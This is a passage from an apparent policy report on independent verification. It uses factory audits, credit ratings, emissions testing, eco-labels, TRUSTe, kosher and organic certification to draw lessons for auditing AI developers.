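- When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations than when the brand paid.
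- When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4 per cent fewer.
- Mixed teams of men and women reported 7 per cent more than all-male teams.
- Training helped too. If the best-trained member of a team had taken seven more of the company's courses, the team reported about one more violation.

Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so the effect of payment could partly reflect other differences between the audits that factories paid for and those that brands paid for. Managers told the researchers, however, that a factory's record did not influence who paid. The study also measures only what auditors reported, because nobody repeated the inspections. Brands nearly always decided which factories the company would audit, so a factory that paid often had little say in whether the company audited it. This may partly explain why the difference is only 8 per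 cent, whereas false reports were routine in Gujarat, where the plant both paid and chose the auditor. The two figures measure different things, though, and cannot be compared directly.

### Six ways to lose independence

Bribery is the most obvious form of capture, and some plants in Gujarat came close to it by buying a report for as little as $200. Paying auditors from a central fund does not prevent bribes, because a plant can still pay the auditor privately. Backchecks make bribes more expensive, because an auditor who is more likely to be caught will want more money.

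A verifier that fears losing a client can go easy on it even if the client offers nothing improper. The verifier knows that a competitor would be easier to please, so it decides doubtful cases in the client's favour. The Illinois and California laws forbid fees that depend on the result, but they don't remove this fear, because the client can still hire another verifier next year.

A verifier's staff may also hope to work for the firms they judge, a problem known as the revolving door. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other companies. A waiting period between the two jobs might have prevented this, but changing who pays the agency would not have.

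A shared outlook is harder to detect, because the verifier may sincerely believe in its own judgement. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot remain impartial, however hard they try. The factory study's finding on returning auditors is consistent with this, although fear of losing the client could produce the same result. In Gujarat, auditing firms changed their reporting when the rules changed, so their outlook can't have been fixed. But random assignment often gave them clients they had no relationship with, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that distance from the effect of money. Rotating auditors would help counter a shared outlook, but it would also remove people who know where to look for problems.

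A verifier that takes no money from a firm can still depend on it for access. Evaluators of AI models often face this problem, because most of what they need to see belongs to the developer. If a developer can refuse to let a critical evaluator test its next model, the evaluator has a reason to go easy on the developer. A new payment system would not remove this pressure, but a legal right to see the necessary material would weaken it.

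Ownership can influence judgement too. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5 per cent of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of important companies in these investors' portfolios more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment.

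### The accreditor has paying clients too

Accreditors are supposed to catch lenient certifiers, but most of them depend on certifiers' fees. The same honesty condition applies to them, with b as the income an accreditor keeps by overlooking a certifier's poor work and f as the yearly profit it would lose if people stopped trusting it.

An accreditor is probably less likely to be caught than a certifier. Someone must first find out that a certificate was wrong, then show that the certifier was careless, and then show that the accreditor should have noticed. If a bad certificate has a 50 per cent chance of coming to light, and the blame then has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the accreditor, the accreditor has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. With the same profit and discount factor as before, the gain needed to tempt the accreditor falls from $9 million to $1.8 million.

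Accreditors also have fewer clients than certifiers do, so one large certifier may supply a substantial share of an accreditor's income. Europe's national accreditors are better protected from pressure by such a client than American ones are, because they have no rivals at home. Peer evaluation makes leniency more likely to be discovered, but the evaluators have the same kind of clients and so may share the accreditor's outlook.

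This argument comes from the model. Duflo, Jiang, Short and their colleagues studied verifiers, not the accreditors that judge them, so their results do not prove that accreditors are lax. But the results are a reason to ask who pays the accreditor and who checks its work before treating accreditation as a cure for a certifier's conflict of interest.

### Can reputation keep a verifier honest?

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* cites several studies in which the source of payment affected rating agencies' ratings. It also sets out the agencies' defence, which other verifiers use too, that their business depends on trust, so no single fee could be worth the damage of a scandal.

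The defence is sound in some markets. A laboratory that approves faulty kettles will hear about it within months from many angry customers, who will know whose mark was on the box. If the laboratory also has hundreds of clients, no single client is worth the risk. In the model's terms, p is high, s is low and the loss follows quickly.

Auditors' reputations achieved little in Gujarat, even though the head of the regulator said that the board knew the good auditors from the bad. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 auditors' reports with backchecks at plants that had hired them. Fifteen auditors appeared to under-report pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The other two were about right. More accurate auditors seemed to earn more, with a fairly good auditor earning about 12 per cent more than a fairly poor one, and their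 clients suffered fewer costly penalties. Cleaner plants may have hired them to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference in audit fees could be due to chance. If they are right, accurate auditing paid better, but only in a small part of the market, because dirty plants wanted reports that understated their pollution and could easily buy them.

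Reputation is also a weak check when the person who decides is not the one who will suffer. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. The simple condition implies that Andersen as a whole should have refused to approve misleading accounts. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled its account. Andersen collapsed after the scandal, so the penalty was real, but the prospect of it had not been enough to deter those partners.

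Some verifiers keep their customers even after a public failure, as the large rating agencies did after the financial crisis. If a verifier loses only a tenth of its business after a scandal, the limit in the earlier example falls from $9 million to $0.9 million, even with a 50 per cent chance of discovery. An issuer whose certificate firms cannot do without therefore has more power and less reason to fear being wrong.

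Delay has a similar effect. If a lenient certificate is discovered only after ten years, the verifier keeps its profit in the meantime and discounts the later loss. The limit then falls from $9 million to about $3.1 million, or to about $0.3 million if the chance of discovery is 5 per cent. The manager who signed the certificate may also have retired by the time it is discovered.

Reputation is least effective at keeping verifiers careful when disasters are rare. Suppose that careless verification leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. After ten years there is still about a 90 per cent chance that nothing has happened and the careless verifier's record looks as good as a careful one's. Clients may even prefer the careless verifier, because its audits were cheaper and caused less trouble. The public may also blame a careful verifier for a disaster it could not have prevented,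 since even good precautions leave some risk. Strausz's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that buyers always learn the truth.

Backchecks can expose a lenient verifier before anything goes wrong. In Gujarat, the colleges had a 20 per cent chance of repeating any given reading. If they chose each plant independently, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants would have faced an 89 per cent chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them. The colleges could return within days and measure the same pollutant in the same place by the same method. But a second opinion on whether an AI developer has reduced a catastrophic risk far enough would be much easier to dispute.

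## What happens when certifiers and seals compete?

A firm that can choose its verifier may choose the one most likely to pass it. This practice, called certification shopping, matters for AI because several proposals rely on competition between private regulators. Hadfield, Clark and Ball all expect several of them to find cheaper or better methods than a single one would.

Verifiers can compete in two ways. Several certifiers may apply one standard, as BSI, Schellman and Sensiba do with ISO/IEC 42001. They cannot openly offer easier requirements, so they compete on price, speed and reputation, and perhaps on how leniently they interpret the evidence. Alternatively, several organisations may each write a standard and offer their own seal. Anyone can then compare the requirements, though few shoppers will do so. The FRONTIER Act would combine the two. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks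 and methods, so a developer's choice of IVO would also determine how it is tested.

### Why a firm may avoid the most lenient certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why those shopping for a certifier don't always choose the most lenient one. In the model, a sponsor, such as the owner of a new technology, chooses among certifiers that differ in how far they favour sponsors over users. The chosen certifier studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Users know how friendly each certifier is to sponsors, so they ignore endorsements from one that endorses everything. The sponsor therefore does best with the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

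Suppose, to simplify, that buyers expect to lose $2 by adopting a product, judging by what they can see. Its hidden quality could add up to $10 to its value or subtract up to $10, with every amount equally likely. A certifier that cared only about buyers would endorse the product when its hidden quality was worth at least $2, which happens 40 per cent of the time. A certifier that favours the sponsor more might endorse anything above −$6, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The hidden quality of what it endorses averages $2, midway between −$6 and $10. That offsets the $2 loss buyers expected, so they break even on average and are just willing to follow the endorsement.

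If the product looked worse, with a visible loss of $4, this certifier would convince nobody. The sponsor would need one that rejected anything below −$2, and its chance of an endorsement would fall to 60 per cent. Sponsors with a good reputation can therefore use lenient certifiers, while weaker sponsors need strict ones. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found this pattern among bodies that set technical standards, where better standards tended to go to the bodies friendlier to sponsors.

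Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the standard is more attractive. These results depend on users knowing how lenient each certifier is and bearing the loss if the certifier is wrong, and neither condition holds for car exhausts.

### Emissions tests: many certifiers, one standard

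New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. It fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. Drivers want their cars to pass, even though other people breathe the exhaust. A garage earns far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test, and drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

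Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. After they adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, every additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed, each extra rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. Several comparisons suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers:

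- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet had no customers to lose, and rivals nearby did not make them more lenient.
- The effect was almost three times as large for cars from before the 2001 model year, whose test results are easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones.
- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly as established ones.
- Rivals made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around.

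The average effect is small, and a recent study from Chile offers a good explanation. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, and about half the markets have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a rival entered, the pass rate for smog tests at existing stations rose from 90 per cent to about 95, so they rejected half as many polluting cars. The rise was largest where a monopoly ended. It began at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to be known for easy passes by the time it did. Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent.

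Adding another station changes little once several already compete. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, and found almost no effect. The New York figure therefore measures the effect of adding one more rival to an already competitive market, and may greatly understate the total effect of competition.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to one operator, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do. Firms would compete once, in a public tender, instead of for each driver. Inspections might take longer without competition, which shortened them by 26 per cent, though some of that saving may have come from careless work. Another option is to assign each driver to a station, much as researchers assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat.

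A stricter standard does not solve the problem if certifiers compete by not applying it. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which legitimate repairs cannot explain.

### Credit ratings: lower quality without shopping

Moody's and S&P long dominated American bond ratings, and regulators hoped that a strong third agency would improve the quality of ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's expansion to test whether it would. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

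As Fitch's share of an industry rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings there, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one comparison, where Fitch's share was low, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment-grade", but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

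Shopping cannot explain this well, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits that make a good reputation worth protecting. Under the honesty condition in the previous section, if rivals cut a verifier's yearly profit from $2 million to $1 million and a lenient certificate has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered, the gain needed to tempt the verifier falls from $9 million to $4.5 million.

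Other studies had different results. *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market* (van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink, 2022) reports that Bae and colleagues found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings in almost the same period. The paper's own results for mortgage securities were mixed. Kroll, a small agency, became more generous when Moody's gained market share, but DBRS, another small agency, did not. In ratings of insurance companies, the arrival of a second agency improved the information. Competition also seems to help among stock analysts. Investors pay them indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may take 20 years to mature.

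Shopping for ratings is easier when they are private, because only a few investors see them. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* describes research from Columbia Business School in June 2026, which found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. American life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets at the end of 2025, or 12 per cent of their rated credit, up from less than 2 per cent in 2018.

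Insurers benefit from generous ratings because they can hold less capital against highly rated bonds. An insurer holding a $100 million bond rated BBB must set aside about $1.5 million, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+ or BB, which are below investment grade. Both the issuer and the user of the rating therefore gain from leniency, and no one in the transaction is Lerner and Tirole's sceptical user. Smaller agencies issued about 7,000 private ratings in 2023, up from 2,000 four years earlier, while the three largest stayed at about 1,000, according to IMF figures in Institutional Investor. Kroll and Morningstar DBRS, two of the smaller agencies, say they apply the same methods to private and public ratings, and Morningstar calls the study's conclusions "severely flawed". The researchers could not see which agency had rated the assets that suffered losses, so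 their results do not show that any particular agency was lax.

### When a rival label raises standards, and when it lowers them

A rival standard can do something that a rival certifier cannot: it can bring in firms for which the existing standard is too expensive. Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, modelled a label run by an environmental group, which wants the greatest total improvement, and one run by an industry, which wants the greatest profit. Firms differ in how cheaply they can improve, and each chooses the label that pays best, or none. Buyers understand both labels perfectly and certifiers make no mistakes, so confusion and fraud play no part. In the simplest case, firms' costs are spread evenly:

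| Labels on offer | Standard | Share of firms | Improvement (standard × share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's label alone | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry's label alone | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both: environmental group's label | 9.00 | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Both: industry's label | 1.53 | 42.3% | 0.65 |

Nearly half of the environmental group's members switch to the industry's label. Because the firms that can improve most cheaply stay with the stricter label, the industry relaxes its standard to suit the rest. The industry's label also attracts firms that previously had none. The total improvement with both labels is 1.40, the same as with the strict label alone.

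With other costs, the total can rise or fall. Two labels helped when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not, because the strict label suited the leaders and the looser one brought in the others. A second label did harm when firms had similar costs, or when all but a few could improve cheaply, because a single strict label could have covered most of the industry. In one such simulation, the environmental group relaxed its standard, but its share of firms still fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

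Who enters also matters. In this model, adding an environmental group's label to an industry's label always helps the environment, but adding an industry's label to an environmental group's may not. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, a model of rivalry among campaigning groups, finds that competition raises standards when the number of groups is fixed, but that newcomers with their own labels lower them.

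The best-known rivalry of this kind is in forestry. Environmental groups including Greenpeace founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. Campaigners attacked SFI for years, and in 2005 they ran a full-page newspaper advertisement calling it "a historic greenwashing effort". By about 2012 the FSC covered 143 million hectares worldwide, while SFI and the other labels under an umbrella organisation, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), covered 232 million.

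The looser labels came to cover more land. But SFI became stricter in some respects, whereas Fischer and Lyon's model predicts that an industry label will loosen when it faces a strict rival. SFI first relied on companies to report on themselves, later brought in outside auditors, and separated from the trade association in 2007. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that public comparisons with the FSC drove such changes. Fischer and Lyon acknowledge that their model leaves out campaigns against the weaker label, which may be why it fits this case badly. This evidence doesn't show how well either label protects forests, or how far the FSC would have spread without a rival.

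LEED, the green-building label that Fathom cites as a precedent for IVOs, has faced a similar challenge. An industry coalition objected to LEED's restrictions on some plastics and forest products and promoted a weaker label, Green Globes.

### Credential inflation

When a seal becomes easier to obtain, buyers learn less from it. This is one form of credential inflation, and Bayes' rule shows how large the loss can be. If π is the share of firms that are safe, a the share of safe firms that pass and b the share of unsafe firms that pass, the probability that a holder is safe is

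πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

Suppose half of all firms are safe. A strict certifier passes 90 per cent of safe firms and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, so a firm with its seal is 90 per cent likely to be safe. A lax certifier passes 98 per cent of safe firms and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, so a firm with its seal is 62 per cent likely to be safe, not much better than the 50 per cent for a firm picked at random.

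A seal can also spread because firms have really improved. The last column of the table keeps the strict test but assumes that 90 per cent of firms are now safe:

| Among 1,000 firms | Strict seal | Lax seal | Strict seal after firms improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firms | 500 | 500 | 900 |
| Firms with the seal | 500 | 790 | 820 |
| Holders that are safe | 90% | 62% | 99% |
| Firms without the seal that are safe | 10% | 5% | 50% |

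About four firms in five hold the seal in both of the last two columns, so we can't tell from its popularity whether standards have fallen. To find out, someone has to repeat the tests or check what happened later. In Chile, pass rates rose while the air got worse, which points to falling standards.

Leniency also makes firms without a seal look more suspicious, as the bottom row shows. Because nearly every safe firm has the lax seal, only 5 per cent of firms without it are safe, compared with 10 per cent under the strict seal. Firms may therefore find it harder to do without a certificate even as buyers learn less from it.

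Buyers also learn less when every firm they compare holds the same certificate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud are all certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Each may have improved its procedures to qualify, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate alone which of them manages AI best.

### TRUSTe: a seal that attracted the wrong websites

To apply Bayes' rule, we need the share of safe firms among applicants, which may differ from the share in the whole market. Dubious firms often have the most to gain from a seal, so if it is easy to get, they will apply in large numbers, a problem economists call adverse selection.

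TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that many websites displayed. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared its list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and submitted fresh email addresses to see whether spam followed. The sample contained more than 500,000 popular sites. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe's sites as untrustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications* (Edelman 2009) reports that this was more than twice the rate among uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. Visitors were therefore wrong to take the seal as a good sign, although most certified sites were harmless.

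BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its seal was a weak sign that a site was trustworthy. Yet TRUSTe remained the best-known seal. A stricter rival puts little pressure on a lax one if visitors cannot tell them apart. Edelman (2006) also noted that certifiers earned money for each certificate they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

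TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something before being certified. This does not refute Edelman's finding, because a site can improve to earn a seal and still be worse than average. TRUSTe's better defence is that it certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spyware and spam. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

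The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, later accused TRUSTe of failing more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the yearly client recertifications it had promised (FTC, 2015). The FTC also said TRUSTe had let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). The final order forbids it to misrepresent its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes.

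Consumer groups called the sum TRUSTe paid to settle with the FTC "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC answered that it was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it skipped, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The sum comes to less than $200 for each missed review. A certifier that expects to lose only part of its fee for a skipped review, and only if it is caught, has little financial reason to do the review.

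### Kosher food: rivals that stayed strict

Hundreds of agencies certify kosher food in the United States. Manufacturers pay them and can switch between them, so one might expect a rush to the most lenient. In the early twentieth century something like this happened, and fraud was common in the kosher meat trade. Timothy Lytton, a law professor, describes in *Kosher* (2013) how the system became reliable without losing its competition. He credits several conditions:

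- Observant Jews care a great deal about mistakes, know which agencies are strict and warn one another. They are a minority of the people who buy kosher food, but an agency they reject loses its value to manufacturers.
- Agencies depend on one another. A certified biscuit may contain oils and flavourings that other agencies certified, so one lax agency can spoil the products of many others. Agencies therefore watch their rivals and refuse ingredients from those they distrust.
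- The largest agencies have so many clients that they can afford to lose one.
- Many of the people who run agencies and inspect factories share the religious commitment of the strictest buyers.

These conditions reverse the usual incentive. A manufacturer shopping for a certifier wants one that strict consumers and other agencies accept, much as Lerner and Tirole's sponsor needs one that users believe. Kosher certification shows that competing certifiers can keep a demanding standard, but they have also failed at times. In a 2006 scandal in Monsey, New York, a trusted butcher sold non-kosher chicken as kosher. Lytton's evidence comes mainly from history and interviews, and it doesn't show how often certifiers make mistakes. Nobody has repeated a random sample of kosher inspections, as the engineering colleges did with audits in Gujarat.

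Some of these conditions could arise in AI. Many AI agents run on another company's model, so a certifier of agents might refuse to rely on a lax verifier's work on the model, as a kosher agency refuses a doubtful ingredient. Large companies that buy agents would also suffer if the agents leaked data or issued wrong refunds, so they have a reason to learn which seals are strict. Catastrophic risks are more like car exhaust, because most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers and have no say in which verifier it hires.

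## What did public supervision do for the organic label?

Kosher certifiers watch one another with little help from the state. Organic food once had a similar market of rival labels, until Congress replaced their definitions with a single public standard. But farms still choose and pay a private certifier, so the organic label shows how much a government can achieve by supervising private verifiers without changing who pays them.

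### From many labels to one

Starting in the 1970s, groups of growers such as California Certified Organic Farmers wrote their own definitions of organic farming and certified members against them. Several states also passed laws with their own definitions. Shoppers could not easily tell what "organic" meant on a given packet, and a company buying ingredients from several states might find that they met different rules.

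The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to set national standards, so that "organic" would mean the same thing everywhere and food could move more easily between states. USDA took ten years to write them. Its first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge, and drew more than 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile. The final rules, issued in December 2000, ban all three and took full effect in October 2002. Farmers, environmentalists and consumer advocates have seats on an advisory board, and USDA may not allow a synthetic substance in organic farming unless the board has recommended it.

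A farm can sell food without a certificate, but unless it is very small, it cannot call the food organic. Because the law sets this requirement, an organic certifier is closer to a licensed agent of the state than to a de facto regulator.

The European Union passed its own organic law in 1991. Most member states also rely on private certifiers, though Denmark uses public inspectors.

### What USDA adds and what it leaves alone

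USDA sets the organic standard and accredits the certifiers who apply it. In 2017 it oversaw about 80 certifiers, some of them state governments. Together they had certified more than 31,000 farms and businesses worldwide. USDA audits certifiers and can suspend or revoke their accreditation, without which they cannot certify to the USDA standard. Certifiers must inspect every operation at least once a year. Unlike the Joint Commission, they may not require more than the national rules do. A farm that loses its certificate can appeal to USDA, which publishes its decisions.

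USDA is also accountable for its own work. Its inspector general can investigate the organic programme and publish the results, and Congress can change the law.

Public supervision did not remove the certifiers' conflict of interest. Farms still pay their fees, so a certifier can please a farm by looking less closely. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) reported that inspectors usually gave days or weeks of notice and that hardly anyone tested grain for pesticides. USDA also had few resources. According to DTN's *Organic Imports Questioned* (2017), its organic programme had 35 staff and a budget of $9.1 million in 2017 to oversee a market worth about $47 billion, which works out to 19 cents for every $1,000 of sales.

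Organic rules are hard to check in a laboratory because they govern how people produce food. The Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobbying group, says certifiers must test samples from at least 5 per cent of their operations each year. Nobody may sell food as organic if its residue of a prohibited pesticide exceeds 5 per cent of the limit for ordinary food. But a pesticide test will not detect synthetic fertiliser, and some weedkillers break down before harvest. A positive result can also come from a neighbour's spray. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on what they see in the fields and on the farm's records, which a dishonest farmer can falsify.

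### Seven years of false grain

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer who also ran a grain brokerage, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, over 90 per cent of it falsely labelled as organic. His sales came to at least $142 million, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, 2019). In 2016 his sales equalled about 7 per cent of comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8 per cent of organic soybeans. Farmers fed most of the grain to chickens and cattle, and thousands of shoppers paid extra for "organic" meat from these animals.

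Constant's certificate was genuine, and some of his crops were organic. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) describes how an inspector could visit a small working organic farm, whose harvest Constant later mixed with a much larger amount of conventional grain. He also sprayed certified fields with banned chemicals. If 5 per cent of operations are tested each year, a randomly chosen one has only about a 30 per cent chance of being tested at least once in seven years.

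An early warning came when a processor in Nevada had soybeans from Constant's brokerage tested. The laboratory found genetically modified beans, at 20 per cent in one sample. The brokerage blamed the processor's plant. "We had the paper trail," its representative said in ENN's *Contamination Incident Raises Concerns Over GMO Threat To Organic Industry*. Nevada's state certifier investigated without result and USDA did nothing, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*.

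Other grain sellers eventually exposed him by telling federal investigators that his prices were too low for organic crops. Mark Kastel of the Cornucopia Institute, a watchdog that assisted the investigation, told The Counter that the investigation would never have happened without them. Constant kept his certificate until he gave it up voluntarily in mid-2017, according to AndNowUKnow's *Farmer Charged in $140 Million Organic Fraud Scheme*. A court later sentenced him to more than ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit over $120 million. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received between three months and two years. No private label could have imposed such penalties, but the fraud had already lasted seven years.

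A certifier can look for this kind of fraud by comparing a farm's sales with what its land could produce. If 1,000 certified acres yield about 120 bushels of corn each, the farm cannot honestly sell 500,000 bushels of its own organic corn. The comparison works only if the certifier sees all the sales, and a brokerage makes sales easier to hide. It also cannot detect chemicals sprayed on certified fields. Kastel told Morris (2018), in *Missouri Farmer Pleads Guilty To $140 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme*, that finding those chemicals takes skilled auditors who can trace every chemical used on a crop.

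### Imports that nobody checked

In 2017 the Washington Post found that large shipments of conventional corn and soy had entered the United States as organic, according to KQED. USDA investigated and withdrew a Turkish company's certification. That September, the USDA Office of Inspector General published an audit, *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements*, that explained how such shipments could get through. Auditors visited seven ports of entry and found no system for checking the documents that were supposed to prove a shipment was organic. USDA required import certificates only for shipments from some countries. Customs officers, who controlled the border, had no authority to review the certificates and little capacity to do so, according to USDA's *Organic Import Oversight* (2018).

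Some genuine organic food also lost its organic status at the border. When inspectors found pests in a shipment, the owner could have it fumigated with a chemical that organic rules prohibit, and USDA could not ensure that nobody then sold it as organic. Staff at USDA's plant-health agency had noticed the problem in 2015.

The inspector general also examined how USDA decided that other countries' organic rules were as good as its own. For one trading partner, USDA had listed 68 procedural and 28 technical differences, but its letter of approval imposed conditions on only two subjects, wine and antibiotics. The auditors could not tell from USDA's internal records how officials had resolved the rest. Foreign rules don't have to be identical, so this does not prove the approval was wrong. The audit also did not measure how much food falsely labeled organic reached shops.

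### India: relying on another country's accreditor

India's rules did not qualify as equivalent, so in 2006 USDA arranged for an Indian government agency, the Agricultural and Processed Food Products Export Development Authority (APEDA), to accredit certifiers in India. Those certifiers would certify farms to the American standard. USDA was supposed to audit APEDA's system every two years, but by 2017 it had fallen behind schedule in India and in the other two countries with such an agreement, Israel and New Zealand. Officials blamed tight travel budgets and too few auditors, among other things.

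USDA ended the arrangement with India in January 2021. USDA's *Organic Oversight in India* explains that the department could not directly observe many certifiers and farms there or enforce its rules against them. Exporters had until July 2022 to obtain a certificate from a certifier that USDA itself accredits, according to USDA's *International Trade Policies*. Farms still choose their certifier, but USDA can now discipline that certifier directly.

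The European Union had a similar problem. From 2020, authorities in its member states found ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to kill salmonella, in "organic" Indian sesame. They filed about 90 notifications, covering thousands of tons. The EU General Court's *Ecocert India Pte Ltd v European Commission* (2024) shows how one exporter passed its certifier's checks:

1. Ecocert India took over the exporter's supervision in May 2020 and reviewed its documents remotely because of the pandemic.
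2. It issued eight certificates for sesame before anyone visited the site.
3. A planned inspection in September found nothing wrong.
4. In November, after Ecocert India had learned of contaminated sesame from the exporter, its auditors arrived unannounced. They found that the exporter had access to a fumigation chamber for its conventional products and did not keep organic goods properly labelled.

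The auditors knew what to look for by the last visit, so surprise alone may not explain why they found more. Ecocert India argued that only one of its 520 comparable clients was involved and that few people had known of the risk. The court noted that Ecocert India's French parent company had dealt with contaminated organic goods as early as 2015. APEDA had criticised Ecocert India's inexperienced inspectors and lack of unannounced visits and penalised the certifier, but then renewed its accreditation.

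The European Commission was stricter. It removed Ecocert India and several other certifiers from its list for India in January 2022, and six more that November, according to Soil Association's *Updated list of EU approved certification bodies operating in third countries*. The court upheld Ecocert India's removal. The European Commission reports that APEDA itself later withdrew accreditation from more certifiers. Removal did not put Ecocert India out of business, since Ecocert told clients that a private label for organic textiles still accepted its certificates.

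### The American reform of 2024

Congress ordered stronger controls in 2018, and USDA turned them into a rule called Strengthening Organic Enforcement. USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) set out the final version, which took effect on 19 March 2024, six and a half years after the inspector general's audit. Packaging World's *USDA Publishes Strengthening Organic Enforcement Final Rule* quotes a description of it as the biggest update since the 1990 Act. It made five main changes:

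- Every organic shipment into the United States needs an electronic import certificate, issued by a certifier, that gives its origin, quantity and type.
- Importers, exporters and many brokers and traders need certification, including some who never handle the goods.
- Certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5 per cent of their operations each year.
- At annual inspections, certifiers must compare what a business grew or bought with what it sold, and trace products through its records.
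- Certified businesses must have a plan for preventing fraud, as the Australian Department of Agriculture (2024) told its exporters.

USDA later tightened the rule on imports. At first, an importer whose shipment lacked a valid certificate could remove the organic label and sell the food as conventional, losing little more than the higher organic price. USDA ended that option in October 2025, according to Nichols (2025), in *Imports Arriving in the U.S. Without a Valid NOP Import Certificate*.

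The rule also burdens honest businesses. 620 CKRM, a Canadian radio station, reported that organic grain exporters were struggling to reach American buyers after a temporary extension for Canada ended.

By February 2025 up to 95 per cent of import certificates were valid, the head of USDA's organic programme said in The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025). But a valid certificate shows only that a certifier vouched for the shipment. Officials' use of the new data is better evidence. USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) reports that irregularities in the certificates led officials to two importers of Chinese products. One could not show that its goods were organic, and its supplier was suspended. The other sent the offending goods back abroad. Another issue of *Organic Insider* reports that officials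 stopped more than 21 tons of pea protein at the port of Long Beach.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Constant's grain, 2010–2017 | Rival grain sellers | Prices too low for organic crops |
| Imported corn and soy, 2017 | The Washington Post | A newspaper investigation |
| Indian sesame, from 2020 | EU member states | Tests for ethylene oxide |
| Mexican raspberries, 2025 | California's state organic programme | A residue test |
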